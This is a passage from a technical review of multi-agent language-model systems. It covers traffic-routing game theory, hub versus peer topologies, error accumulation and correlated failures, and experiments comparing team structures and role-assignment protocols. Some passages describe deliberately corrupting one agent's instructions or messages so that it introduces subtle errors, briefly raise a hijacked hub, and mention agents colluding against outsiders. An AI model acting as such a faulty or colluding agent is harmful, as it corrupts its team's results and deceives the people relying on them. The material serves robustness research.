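Economists call a game in which a leader moves first and the others respond a Stackelberg game, and the routing version has the same name. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, report two theorems by Roughgarden for parallel roads that all join the same two places. A planner who directs a share $b$ of the traffic can keep the price of anarchy down to

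- $4/(3+b)$ if travel times are linear, which is 1.23 when $b$ is a quarter;
- $1/b$ for travel times in general, which is 4 when $b$ is a quarter, though with no planner there would be no limit at all.

The planner does this by working out the optimal routing and then filling the slowest roads first, since free drivers avoid those. An easier strategy is to spread the directed traffic over all the roads in the optimal proportions, but this wastes some of it on roads that free drivers would fill anyway. On Pigou's roads, a planner who spreads traffic this way has to direct half of it, instead of a quarter, to reach 0.8125 hours. Roughgarden also proved that computing the best strategy is NP-hard, even for parallel roads with linear travel times.

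These guarantees don't hold for networks of every shape. Bonifaci and colleagues prove that whatever share of the traffic the planner directs, short of all of it, there are networks with a single origin and destination on which every strategy does arbitrarily badly. Their example has one long route through a series of bottlenecks. At each bottleneck, another group of drivers can either spend an hour on a side road or cut in. The planner can keep a group on its side road by directing it, but doesn't control enough drivers to do this at every bottleneck. If the planner directs half the traffic and there are 30 bottlenecks, the long route takes about ten hours or more, while the average trip under the optimal routing takes at most 45 minutes.

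Partial control can always reduce the spare capacity that a network needs. When a planner directs a share $b$ of the traffic, a strategy from Bonifaci and colleagues keeps total delay no higher than under the best routing of $1+\sqrt{1-b}$ times as much traffic. That factor is 2 with no control, 1.5 when the planner directs three quarters of the traffic, and 1 with full control. Under a standard formula for queueing delays, enlarging every link's capacity by this factor makes up for the missing control. A designer can therefore sometimes choose between buying capacity and restricting agents' choice of routes.

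*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) applies the theory to self-driving cars, treating them as the directed share of traffic among human drivers. It proves a bound for road networks of any shape with linear travel times. *When Competition Helps* (2025) studies planners who route traffic on behalf of others. In this setting, a single central planner isn't enough to reach the optimum, but several competing planners are.

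Prices can achieve some of what central direction does. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) studies tolls as an alternative to central control, which it describes as often infeasible. On Pigou's roads, a toll that drivers dislike as much as half an hour's delay would split them evenly between the two roads without anyone assigning routes.

### What passes through the hub

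Full central direction avoids the price of anarchy only if the centre can work out a good plan. If each of $N$ agents has $m$ possible actions, the centre has to choose among $m^N$ joint actions at each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of 10 agents with 5 actions each, which have 9,765,625 joint actions. An eleventh agent raises the number to almost 49 million. In practice, a planner has to break the problem into parts and ignore some of the ways the parts affect each other.

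*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning is harder for agents that each act on different information than for agents that all have the same information. A central planner has the easier problem, but only after the agents have sent it everything they know.

A centre has the advantage of requiring fewer links. For $n$ agents, the centralized pattern (a star with the orchestrator as its hub) needs $n-1$ links, while the decentralized pattern needs $n(n-1)/2$.

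| Agents, including the hub | Links in a star | Links if all are connected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 |

But the star puts the whole load on one agent. With 100 agents, the hub has 99 links, and every message between workers goes through it. If each worker sends a report of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the hub must read 198,000 tokens per round. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) finds that adding agents to a star stops helping once the star reaches the limit of the hub's context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Passing work along a chain avoids that limit but loses information at every link.

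Adding intermediate hubs reduces the load, provided they pass on the right information. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, shows that intermediate hubs can forward vote counts without changing the overall majority. Forwarding only each branch's winner can change it. Suppose nine agents in three branches vote 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3 on a proposal. Two of the three branches approve it, but the agents as a whole reject it five to four.

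Some theorems seem to favour central direction. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a result by Ao and colleagues that, if delegating work brings in no new information, an ideal central decision-maker with the same information does at least as well as any network of agents. Anchan and Sen point out that this ideal decision-maker can take in any amount of information without its decisions getting worse.

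Anchan and Sen drop that assumption. They imagine an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, and whose rate of errors rises as its context fills up. With their illustrative numbers, it fails on about 1% of transactions at first, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the hundredth. A fresh agent avoids this build-up but has to work from a summary, which loses some information. Let $\lambda$ be the extra loss per token of context, $k$ the tokens added per transaction, $s$ the length of the summary and $h$ the loss at each handoff. A chain of fresh agents, one per transaction, does better than a single agent when the number of transactions $L$ satisfies

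$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

With their numbers the right-hand side is 21.5, so a single agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. Longer chunks per agent would do better still, since they need fewer handoffs. Anchan and Sen also tested the approach on a real ledger task with one language model. They measured the two kinds of loss and predicted that splitting the work would do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, which it did. They tested nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the results don't show where the advantage begins.

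*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies a coordinator that receives short reports from specialists and can consult the source records before it finishes a plan. A report is then valuable partly because it tells the coordinator where to look in those records.

### How errors accumulate

A hub that reads every report can check it too. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares teams with and without such a check. Each of $n$ agents does a different part of a job and makes an error with probability $p$, and a single surviving error spoils the result. The probability of failure is

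$$1-(1-p)^n \quad \text{without a check, and} \quad 1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n \quad \text{with one,}$$

where $d$ is the share of errors that the hub catches and corrects.

If 10 agents are each wrong 5% of the time, all of them are right in about 60% of runs, and at least one error remains in the other 40%. If a hub catches three quarters of the errors, each agent's effective error rate falls to 1.25%, and an error remains in about 12% of runs. One agent that did all ten parts itself, with the same error rate on each, would also fail 40% of the time, so the number of agents isn't really the cause. Kim and colleagues have measured how much real teams amplify errors, but their averages cover many different tasks, and Banu warns against using them as values in these formulas.

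The formulas assume that errors are independent. If all ten agents instead make the same mistake whenever any of them makes one, errors appear in only 5% of runs rather than 40%, but in those runs every part is wrong and a hub that compares the parts finds no disagreement. Shared mistakes do the most damage when agents work on the same question and vote. If nine agents are each wrong 5% of the time independently, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. If they always go wrong together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single agent.

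Real agents probably fall somewhere between erring independently and all giving the same answer, and experiments have measured how similar their choices are. Anchan and Sen suppose that with probability $\rho$ all the agents give the same answer, right or wrong, and that otherwise they err independently. If each agent is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half, adding voters brings the majority's error rate down towards $\rho\varepsilon$ but never below it. With an individual error rate of 5.5% and $\rho = 0.12$, that floor is about 0.7%. The same correlation between pairs of agents could produce a floor as high as 3.1% if they shared their failures in some other pattern, so a designer can't work out the exact floor from the correlation alone.

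*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a small test in which voting masked 36 of 37 failures by single models. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the models fail independently. One model's failures all came from one of the seven substances in the test, and another's came from three. Two such sets would have a 4 in 7 chance of not overlapping even if they were unrelated.

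Shared errors also affect which results a hub should check. Checking close votes, the natural choice if agreement is a sign of reliability, can miss errors that most voters share. Krishnamaneni models nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In a tenth of cases, a shared failure such as bad evidence misleads most of them. When that failure makes each voter wrong 80% of the time, checking close votes leaves 7.93% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.06% for the same number of random checks. When it makes each voter wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes leaves 9.98% wrong, compared with 9.41% for random checks, because the misled voters now agree too strongly for the vote to be close. Choosing the checks expected to remove the most errors lowers the rate to 6.73%, but the hub must know how likely shared failures are.

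The hub may have the same blind spots as the workers, especially if it runs on the same model. Anchan and Sen account for this by multiplying the share of errors the hub would otherwise catch by the probability that an error's cause doesn't also affect the hub. Suppose the hub in the ten-agent example would otherwise catch three quarters of errors, but half of those errors have causes that also affect it. It then catches only 37.5% of errors, and the failure rate rises from 12% to about 27%.

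More reports don't necessarily help such a hub. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a hub that sees only reports can't tell independent confirmation from several copies of one source. If five agents report the same price because they all read the same outdated web page, the hub can't detect this unless it knows where each one got the price. This is a reason to let the hub see the workers' sources, even though it then has more to read.

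### What the models leave out

The routing results describe traffic that has already reached an equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos list two unrealistic assumptions in their basic model, that drivers know travel times exactly and that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, and they examine what happens without them. The second assumption fails for sixteen agents that share a repository, because each agent's choices noticeably affect the others. The agents may also never reach an equilibrium, because when several learn at once, each has to adapt to others that are changing too.

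The models assume that drivers are selfish but not malicious, and that they don't talk to each other. Agents that can talk might agree to share the roads better, or they might collude against someone outside the group. The models also assume a planner who knows the travel times and cares about everyone's total delay. A navigation company might care only about its own customers. Bonifaci and colleagues show that, on their network, no strategy keeps even those customers' delays within a fixed multiple of the optimal total delay.

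The error formulas leave out specialisation, which might make each agent less likely to err at its own part. They also leave out the hub's own mistakes. If the hub in the ten-agent example ruined 5% of otherwise correct results, the failure rate would be about 16% instead of 12%. An attacker who took over the hub could do far more damage, because every worker's report passes through it.

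## Experiments on who may communicate with whom

There are theoretical reasons for and against putting a hub in charge, but a designer can't work out from them how many errors a real hub catches or how much work its messages take. Kim and colleagues tried to measure both in a large controlled comparison. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one language model, one set of test tasks and one arrangement of agents.

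### One agent against four kinds of team

The arrangements were a single agent and the four kinds of team introduced earlier: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. The independent teams had three agents, and the aggregator neither compared their answers nor took a vote. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator checked the work of three workers and could assign tasks for up to five rounds. The decentralized teams had three agents that debated for three rounds and settled on a joint answer. The hybrid teams used the centralized design but also let the workers send each other a limited number of messages.

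Kim and colleagues used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small, cheap ones such as GPT-5 nano to much stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Within each of the six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), every arrangement had the same prompts and tools.

They also tried to match the computing budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Other figures in the paper suggest that the match was loose. The lone agent could take at most ten steps, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. The centralized teams had almost the same success rate as the lone agents but solved only about a third as many tasks per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Any such mismatch favours the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and their gains less so.

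### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

The results depend far more on the task than on the kind of team. In this table, the changes are relative to the lone agent's score:

| Benchmark and task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: questions that need facts from several websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
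| WorkBench: office jobs such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench: jobs done by typing commands | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| PlanCraft: making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

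Centralized teams raised the share of finance questions answered correctly from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

An example from PlanCraft shows how a team can do so badly. A lone agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid, and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe is instantaneous, and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a necessary job. The task was too short to divide, and the team used much of its budget on messages about it.

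The finance questions suit a team better. A lone agent works through the news and a company's filings one after the other and covers too little of either. In a centralized team, one agent reads the news and regulatory developments, another reads the filings, and a third studies the effect on operations. The three can work at the same time, and the orchestrator combines what they find.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the deciding factor is whether a task divides into parts that agents can do separately. They also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Finance Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same, 0.41 and 0.42, despite their opposite results. The score is little use for predicting results anyway, because one of its three components is how badly teams did on the benchmark.

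Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a simple ratio for comparisons like these:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{performance of the team}}{\text{best performance of one agent with the same total resources}}$$

A team is worth having only if $\Gamma$ is above 1. From the figures above, $\Gamma$ is 1.81 for centralized teams on the finance questions and 0.30 for independent teams on PlanCraft. The first value may be too high, because the single agent was limited to ten steps and might have done better with the team's whole budget.

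### What communication costs

Averages over all six benchmarks separate the effect of the orchestrator from the effect of contact between workers:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Coordination overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |

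Teams with neither an orchestrator nor communication between workers did clearly worse than a lone agent. Adding either one brought the success rate back to about the lone agent's level but took nearly four times as many turns. Adding both took more than six times as many turns without raising the success rate further. However, the independent teams might have done better with a majority vote, so their poor score is partly due to the crude way their answers were combined.

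The centralized and decentralized teams had similar overheads, although in theory a star needs far fewer links. These teams were too small for that difference to appear, since three agents that can all message each other have three links, and so does an orchestrator with three workers.

Larger teams should pull the two apart, but the evidence on them is thin. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns for a team of $n$ agents,

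$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They infer that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. But the points on the curve are averages for different kinds of team, so it mixes the effect of size with the effect of structure. Two kinds of team with three agents each, independent and decentralized, took 11.4 and 26.1 turns. And when Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents directly, from one to nine, the weaker of two Gemini models did best with seven. For the stronger one, centralized teams gained little beyond five.

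### The factors of 17.2 and 4.4

The best-known numbers from this study are its error amplification factors: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. The lone agents already failed more than half of their tasks, so the factor of 17.2 can't mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes as one agent.

Kim and colleagues estimate the factors by analysing the tokens in execution traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. The factors represent the extra work that coordination failures cause. This definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which records no coordination failures for independent teams because their members never interact.

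The more useful measure for most purposes compares failed tasks:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks one agent fails}}$$

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. On the averages in the table, independent teams fail 63.0% of tasks and lone agents 53.4%, a factor of 1.18, compared with 1.01 for centralized teams. An orchestrator is still better than no contact, but the difference is much smaller than that between 4.4 and 17.2. The trace factors also had no significant effect of their own on success rates once the analysis controlled for overhead and efficiency.

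Teams whose members or orchestrator check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a lone agent, and 31.4% fewer on the finance questions, where numbers are easy to verify. The idealised hub in the earlier ten-agent calculation cut failures by about 70%. Orchestrators were best at preventing omissions. Centralized teams left out an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for lone agents. Hybrid teams had the most trouble with coordination. They misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

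### When one member is faulty

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, deliberately made one member of each team unreliable, whereas the agents discussed above made only their natural mistakes. The researchers either rewrote this member's instructions so that it would introduce subtle errors, or altered its messages on their way to the others. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

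Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams (where the agents talk as equals) and 23.7% in chains (where each agent passes its work to the next). The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, without explanation.

The study tested only two systems of each shape, though, and the systems differed in other ways too. One of the hierarchical systems has two debaters and a judge, so when one debater is faulty, the judge still sees an answer from the other. In one of the chains, the faulty agent is the only programmer. One of the flat systems has just two members, so one faulty agent makes up half the team. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to a top agent that sees several versions of the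 same answer.

The effect also depended on the kind of task, with programming scores falling by 22.6% and translation scores by only 4.7%. Some faults helped. In one case an agent noticed a planted bug and asked for a correction, and the programmer also fixed an older bug.

The results also support the worry that a faulty hub does more damage than a faulty worker. In one chain, the team solved 22.0% of the programming problems when the product manager, which sets the task for the others, was faulty, and 26.8% when the programmer was faulty. The two-agent team solved 25.3% when the agent giving the instructions was faulty, and 29.3% when the agent carrying them out was faulty.

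Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies: telling every agent that it may challenge the work it receives, and adding an inspector agent that reads and corrects every message. In a chain of three agents, the weakest structure, a faulty programmer reduced the share of programming problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. With both remedies, the chain solved 75.0% despite the faulty programmer.

A newer experiment produced a very different ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, truncated or altered messages between agents but left the agents themselves unchanged. They used 100 tasks and three recent open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchical teams.

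Zhou and colleagues use "flat" differently, to mean their chain with one extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision. Their hierarchical team has one supervisor and one worker, so the evidence has only one path. Most of the faults affected the last handover of evidence, which the extra link bypasses. When that message went missing, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 points higher than the chain's, but the two rates differed by less than a point when an earlier message went missing.

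Although the two studies name different shapes as best, in both the best team gave the final decision-maker a second source for the information that the fault had spoiled. Collecting the information again can also make up for the fault. In one set of administrative tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a worker's observation got lost partway through. The worker later received the data again in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which the worker did not receive the data again all failed.

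Truncated messages were especially dangerous because the receiving agent often didn't notice that anything was missing. When a truncated message led to failure, the team carried on without any immediate warning 76.2% of the time. This never happened when the evidence didn't arrive at all. A rule that makes agents check each message for every required item may therefore be more useful than one that only confirms delivery.

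### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues also tried to turn their results into a method for choosing an arrangement. They fitted an equation that predicts a system's success rate from such things as the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the score that one agent gets alone. Part of it describes the effect of adding agents, which is proportional to

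$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from the average. This falls to zero at $P = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. Below that, more agents should help, and above it they should do harm. The explanation is plausible, since an agent that already solves most of its tasks leaves a team little to improve but doesn't reduce the cost of its messages.

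The evidence for the exact figure is weak. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data barely determine where the line crosses zero. The 0.236 is statistically significant if the 260 configurations are treated as independent (p = 0.004), but they come from only six benchmarks. Allowing for this raises the p-value to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because the single-agent score passes the stricter test. The term that passes is the score's positive direct effect, which means that teams tend to do well on tasks that a single agent does well on. This would be true even if adding agents never stopped helping.

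They also checked the 45% rule on the two programming benchmarks. It correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, they compared the lone agent with the best of the four teams, and a builder has to choose a team in advance. If one compares the lone agent with the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right for 13 of the 16. In the other three, it predicted a gain, but the teams did slightly worse on average than the lone agent.

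Each score in that check also comes from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be 20 percentage points off in either direction. Noise of this size can create the appearance of a threshold. Suppose that a lone agent and a team are equally good and both solve 45% of tasks in the long run. If the lone agent happens to score 55% on a small test, the team seems to do harm, and if it happens to score 35%, the team seems to help. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, show that the measured slope between gain and single-agent score approaches

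$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda),$$

where $\beta$ is the true slope and $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and there is no true relationship, the slope still comes out at −0.2. The single-agent scores in the check ranged from 5% to 75%, too widely for noise to explain the whole pattern, but it probably made the rule look sharper than it is.

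The full equation has similar limits. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated add very little. The full equation is also the worst of the paper's four versions on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises unnecessary parameters.

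The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back from the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that uses only capability. In a January 2026 Google blog post about an earlier version with 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues describe this as success on "87% of unseen tasks". But those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest, so the figure doesn't measure how well the equation would do on a new kind of task. When they left out a whole benchmark, they found success rates hard to predict.

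It did badly with newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using the web-browsing benchmark. It chose the hybrid team for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team did better each time. The best teams still beat the lone agents, by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for each Gemini model.

### Tests in 2026

The nine original models all date from 2025 or earlier. Several later studies have tested teams with newer models or on other tasks. Yang and Shi applied the 45% rule to customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers. In their centralized team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. They allowed each team about four times as many output tokens as a single agent typically used.

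The team did worse than the lone agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that met the main technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of these combinations, the lone agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the success rate fell from 32.7% to 19.3% in the first and from 34.0% to 12.0% in the second. With no limit on tokens, the team still did not match the lone agent in the first. It did in the second, but used 5.5 times as many tokens as the lone agent typically used.

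About three quarters of the loss came in conversations where the team ran out of tokens. The orchestrator also gave orders to the database agent without having seen a description of the available tools, and only 25% of its orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. Letting the orchestrator see the tools raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the improved team, so it is unclear how much of the loss this flaw caused. Their result is a poor guide to well-designed teams. The small trial does suggest that a seemingly harmless interaction boundary, such as letting only one agent see the tools, can lead an orchestrator to give orders that its workers can't carry out as written.

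To test whether the extra planning caused the team's low score, they also gave a single agent the team's routine of planning and reviewing each action. It scored 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary agent and 12.0% for the team. The planning therefore did no harm, and the team scored lower either because the work was split between agents or because the planning agent couldn't see the tools.

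Contrary to the 45% rule, other studies suggest that weak models may be the least suited to teams. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared eleven models working alone and together. When they had to coordinate, the weakest succeeded about half as often as they did alone, and the strongest also succeeded less often. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on terminal tasks. Larger systems were more accurate only if the underlying model was good enough, and even then accuracy peaked at an intermediate size. These results could be consistent with those of Kim and colleagues if a team needs both members that can coordinate and a task that one of them can't already do well. Nobody has yet established where either limit lies.

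The most favourable results for large teams come from *Agensh* (2026), which gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours on each of five demanding programming tasks and let them organise their own cooperation:

| Agents | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

On one of the tasks, a group of 1,024 agents passed 55.1% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 33.9% for one. Both groups are far larger than the limit of three or four agents that Kim and colleagues inferred. But the comparison holds time constant, not computing. In six hours, 128 agents can use up to 768 agent-hours, while one agent can use only six. The results therefore show that a large group can get further by a deadline, but not that it would beat one agent given the same total amount of computing.

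When studies do match the budget, one agent usually does well. Yang and Shi cite experiments by Tran and Kiela in which a lone agent was best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest. But the size of the budget may matter. *WybeCoder* (2026) studied programs that come with a mathematical proof of correctness. Its GPT-5 team, which splits a proof into smaller goals, benefited from up to about 1,200 model calls, after which starting a second copy of the team worked better. For agents that work sequentially, that point came after about 22 calls. Because Kim and colleagues used small budgets, they could be underestimating what a team can do on long tasks that divide well.

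In most of these experiments, the designer fixed who could talk to whom, but agents can also develop a pattern themselves. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents that trained together for a collective reward came to send their private messages through a hub while paying close attention to what everyone said in public. They combined a star network for private communication with an open network for public communication. None of Kim and colleagues' four teams has this combination.

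Agents don't always use a channel that is open to them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would coordinate through a shared store without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 of its trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. General ability doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5 nano, a small model, coordinated in 45 of 49. The variation came mainly from whether agents wrote anything in the store, since those that found a note generally read it. Replacing one model with another may therefore change how a team communicates, even if the rules stay the same.

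## Experiments on who assigns the roles

Fixing who may talk to whom still leaves open who divides up the work. One agent can give the others their roles, or the agents can choose roles for themselves. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared these options in more than 20,000 test runs. Her protocols include versions of all three arrangements, and the middle one did best, but it is less clear whether the agents' freedom to choose their roles was the reason.

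### Four protocols

The agents in a group worked together on an invented business problem, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. They followed one of four protocols:

1. Coordinator: one agent reads the task and gives each of the others a role and a phase of the work. The others then all work at the same time.
2. Sequential: the agents act one at a time in a fixed order. Each reads everything that the agents before it produced for this task, and then either chooses a role and contributes or sits the task out.
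3. Broadcast: all the agents announce at once which roles they intend to take. They read each other's announcements, and then all make their final choices at once.
4. Shared: all the agents choose their roles and work at the same time. They can look up which roles agents took in earlier tasks, but can't see what anyone is doing in this one.

Coordinator is a form of hierarchical control, and Shared comes close to unconstrained interaction. Sequential is bounded autonomy, since the designer fixes the order and the agents decide the rest. Sequential is also slow because each model call has to wait for the one before it, even though a group of 16 agents needs about as many calls under Sequential (16) as under Coordinator (17).

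A separate AI model marked each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The quality score is

$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{acc}} + s_{\text{comp}} + s_{\text{coh}} + s_{\text{act}}}{16},$$

so it ranges from 0.25 to 1, and a solution with a 3 on every criterion scores 0.75.

| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
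|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

The pilot averaged the two hardest of four difficulty levels, and the later test used only the second hardest, so scores can't be compared across columns. Sequential beat Coordinator by 13% in the pilot and 14% in the later test. The later result is better supported because Dochkina repeated it with two other models, using 120 tasks for each. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 under Sequential and 0.738 under Coordinator, and GLM-5 scored 0.800 and 0.713.

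The largest gap was between Sequential and Shared. Sequential scored 44% higher, with an average of about 2.9 out of 4 compared with 2.0, but this figure comes only from the pilot, which used one small model. Dochkina writes that, among strong models, the protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality and the choice of model about 14%. However, the 44% is the gap between the best and worst protocols, not a share of variation, and nobody has measured that gap on a strong model.

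### Free choice or better information

Sequential differs from Shared in what the agents can see, as well as in when they act. Arranging the pilot scores by who chooses the roles and what the agents see makes the problem clearer:

| | Agents can't see each other's current work | Agents see finished work |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns roles | 0.640 (Coordinator) | no such protocol |
| Agents choose roles | 0.503 (Shared) | 0.724 (Sequential) |

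When agents could not see each other's current work (left-hand column), assigned roles did 27% better than chosen ones. When agents chose their own roles (bottom row), seeing what others had finished raised the score by 44%. These results are better evidence for letting agents see finished work than for letting them choose their roles. Testing whether free choice adds anything would require the experiment missing from the table, in which a coordinator assigns roles to agents working in turn.

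Dochkina also explains the results mostly by the information agents receive. Finished work is a fact about the current task, whereas an announced intention may change and a record of past roles may not apply. The Broadcast result supports this, since hearing the others' intentions raised the score only from 0.503 to 0.510. She attributes the failure of Shared to agents taking the same roles.

Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents began a shared programming project at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the version-control system, with the same name.

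*DPBench* (2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbours at a round table share forks and each needs two to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. When the agents had to act simultaneously, Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 25%, while a program that chose its moves at random got stuck in only 13%. When they took turns, none of the three got stuck. Since taking turns kept even the random program from getting stuck, part of Sequential's advantage may come from the order itself. Taking turns didn't help Claude Opus 4.5, however. It got stuck in 60% of those runs because it waited too often, compared with 55% when the agents acted simultaneously.

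*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing protocol. In its experiments, two agents each receive a separate request to change the same program. The assignments stay fixed, while the experiments vary whether the agents work at the same time and what they can see of each other's work. Many pairs of requests involve changing the same lines of code, though a careful programmer could satisfy both. On these pairs, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 16% of cases when they worked at the same time without knowing of each other. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, they succeeded in 54%, using almost the same number of tokens. A single agent that received both requests succeeded in 62%. Letting two agents exchange messages while they worked at the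 same time raised the success rate only from 16% to 20%.

Across six other combinations of model and programming tool, the success rate averaged 19% when agents worked simultaneously and 60% when they took turns. Choosing roles can't explain any of this gain, because the agents had no choice. The gain depends on the kind of work. When the two changes only had to fit together, taking turns raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 57% to 77%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

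Showing an agent more history can also lead it to overwrite earlier work. When Mediratta and colleagues showed the second agent the history of the first one's edits as well as the resulting code, it overwrote the earlier work in 30% of handovers, up from 15% with the code alone. Records of the agents' reasoning suggest that they often mistook the labelled edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without the labels, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it.

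Seeing finished work also doesn't tell agents what others are about to do. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared a log of completed attempts and still duplicated each other's work. Two of them chose the same next step because one had read the log only at the start of its session, before the other had submitted anything. That agent then posted a note to claim its next direction, but work overlapped again, since a claim helps only if the others reread the right note. Sequential avoids the problem by letting one agent work at a time. With hundreds of agents, the wait would become impractical, so Dochkina suggests letting them work in batches, with the agents in each batch seeing what previous batches produced.

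### What happens without roles

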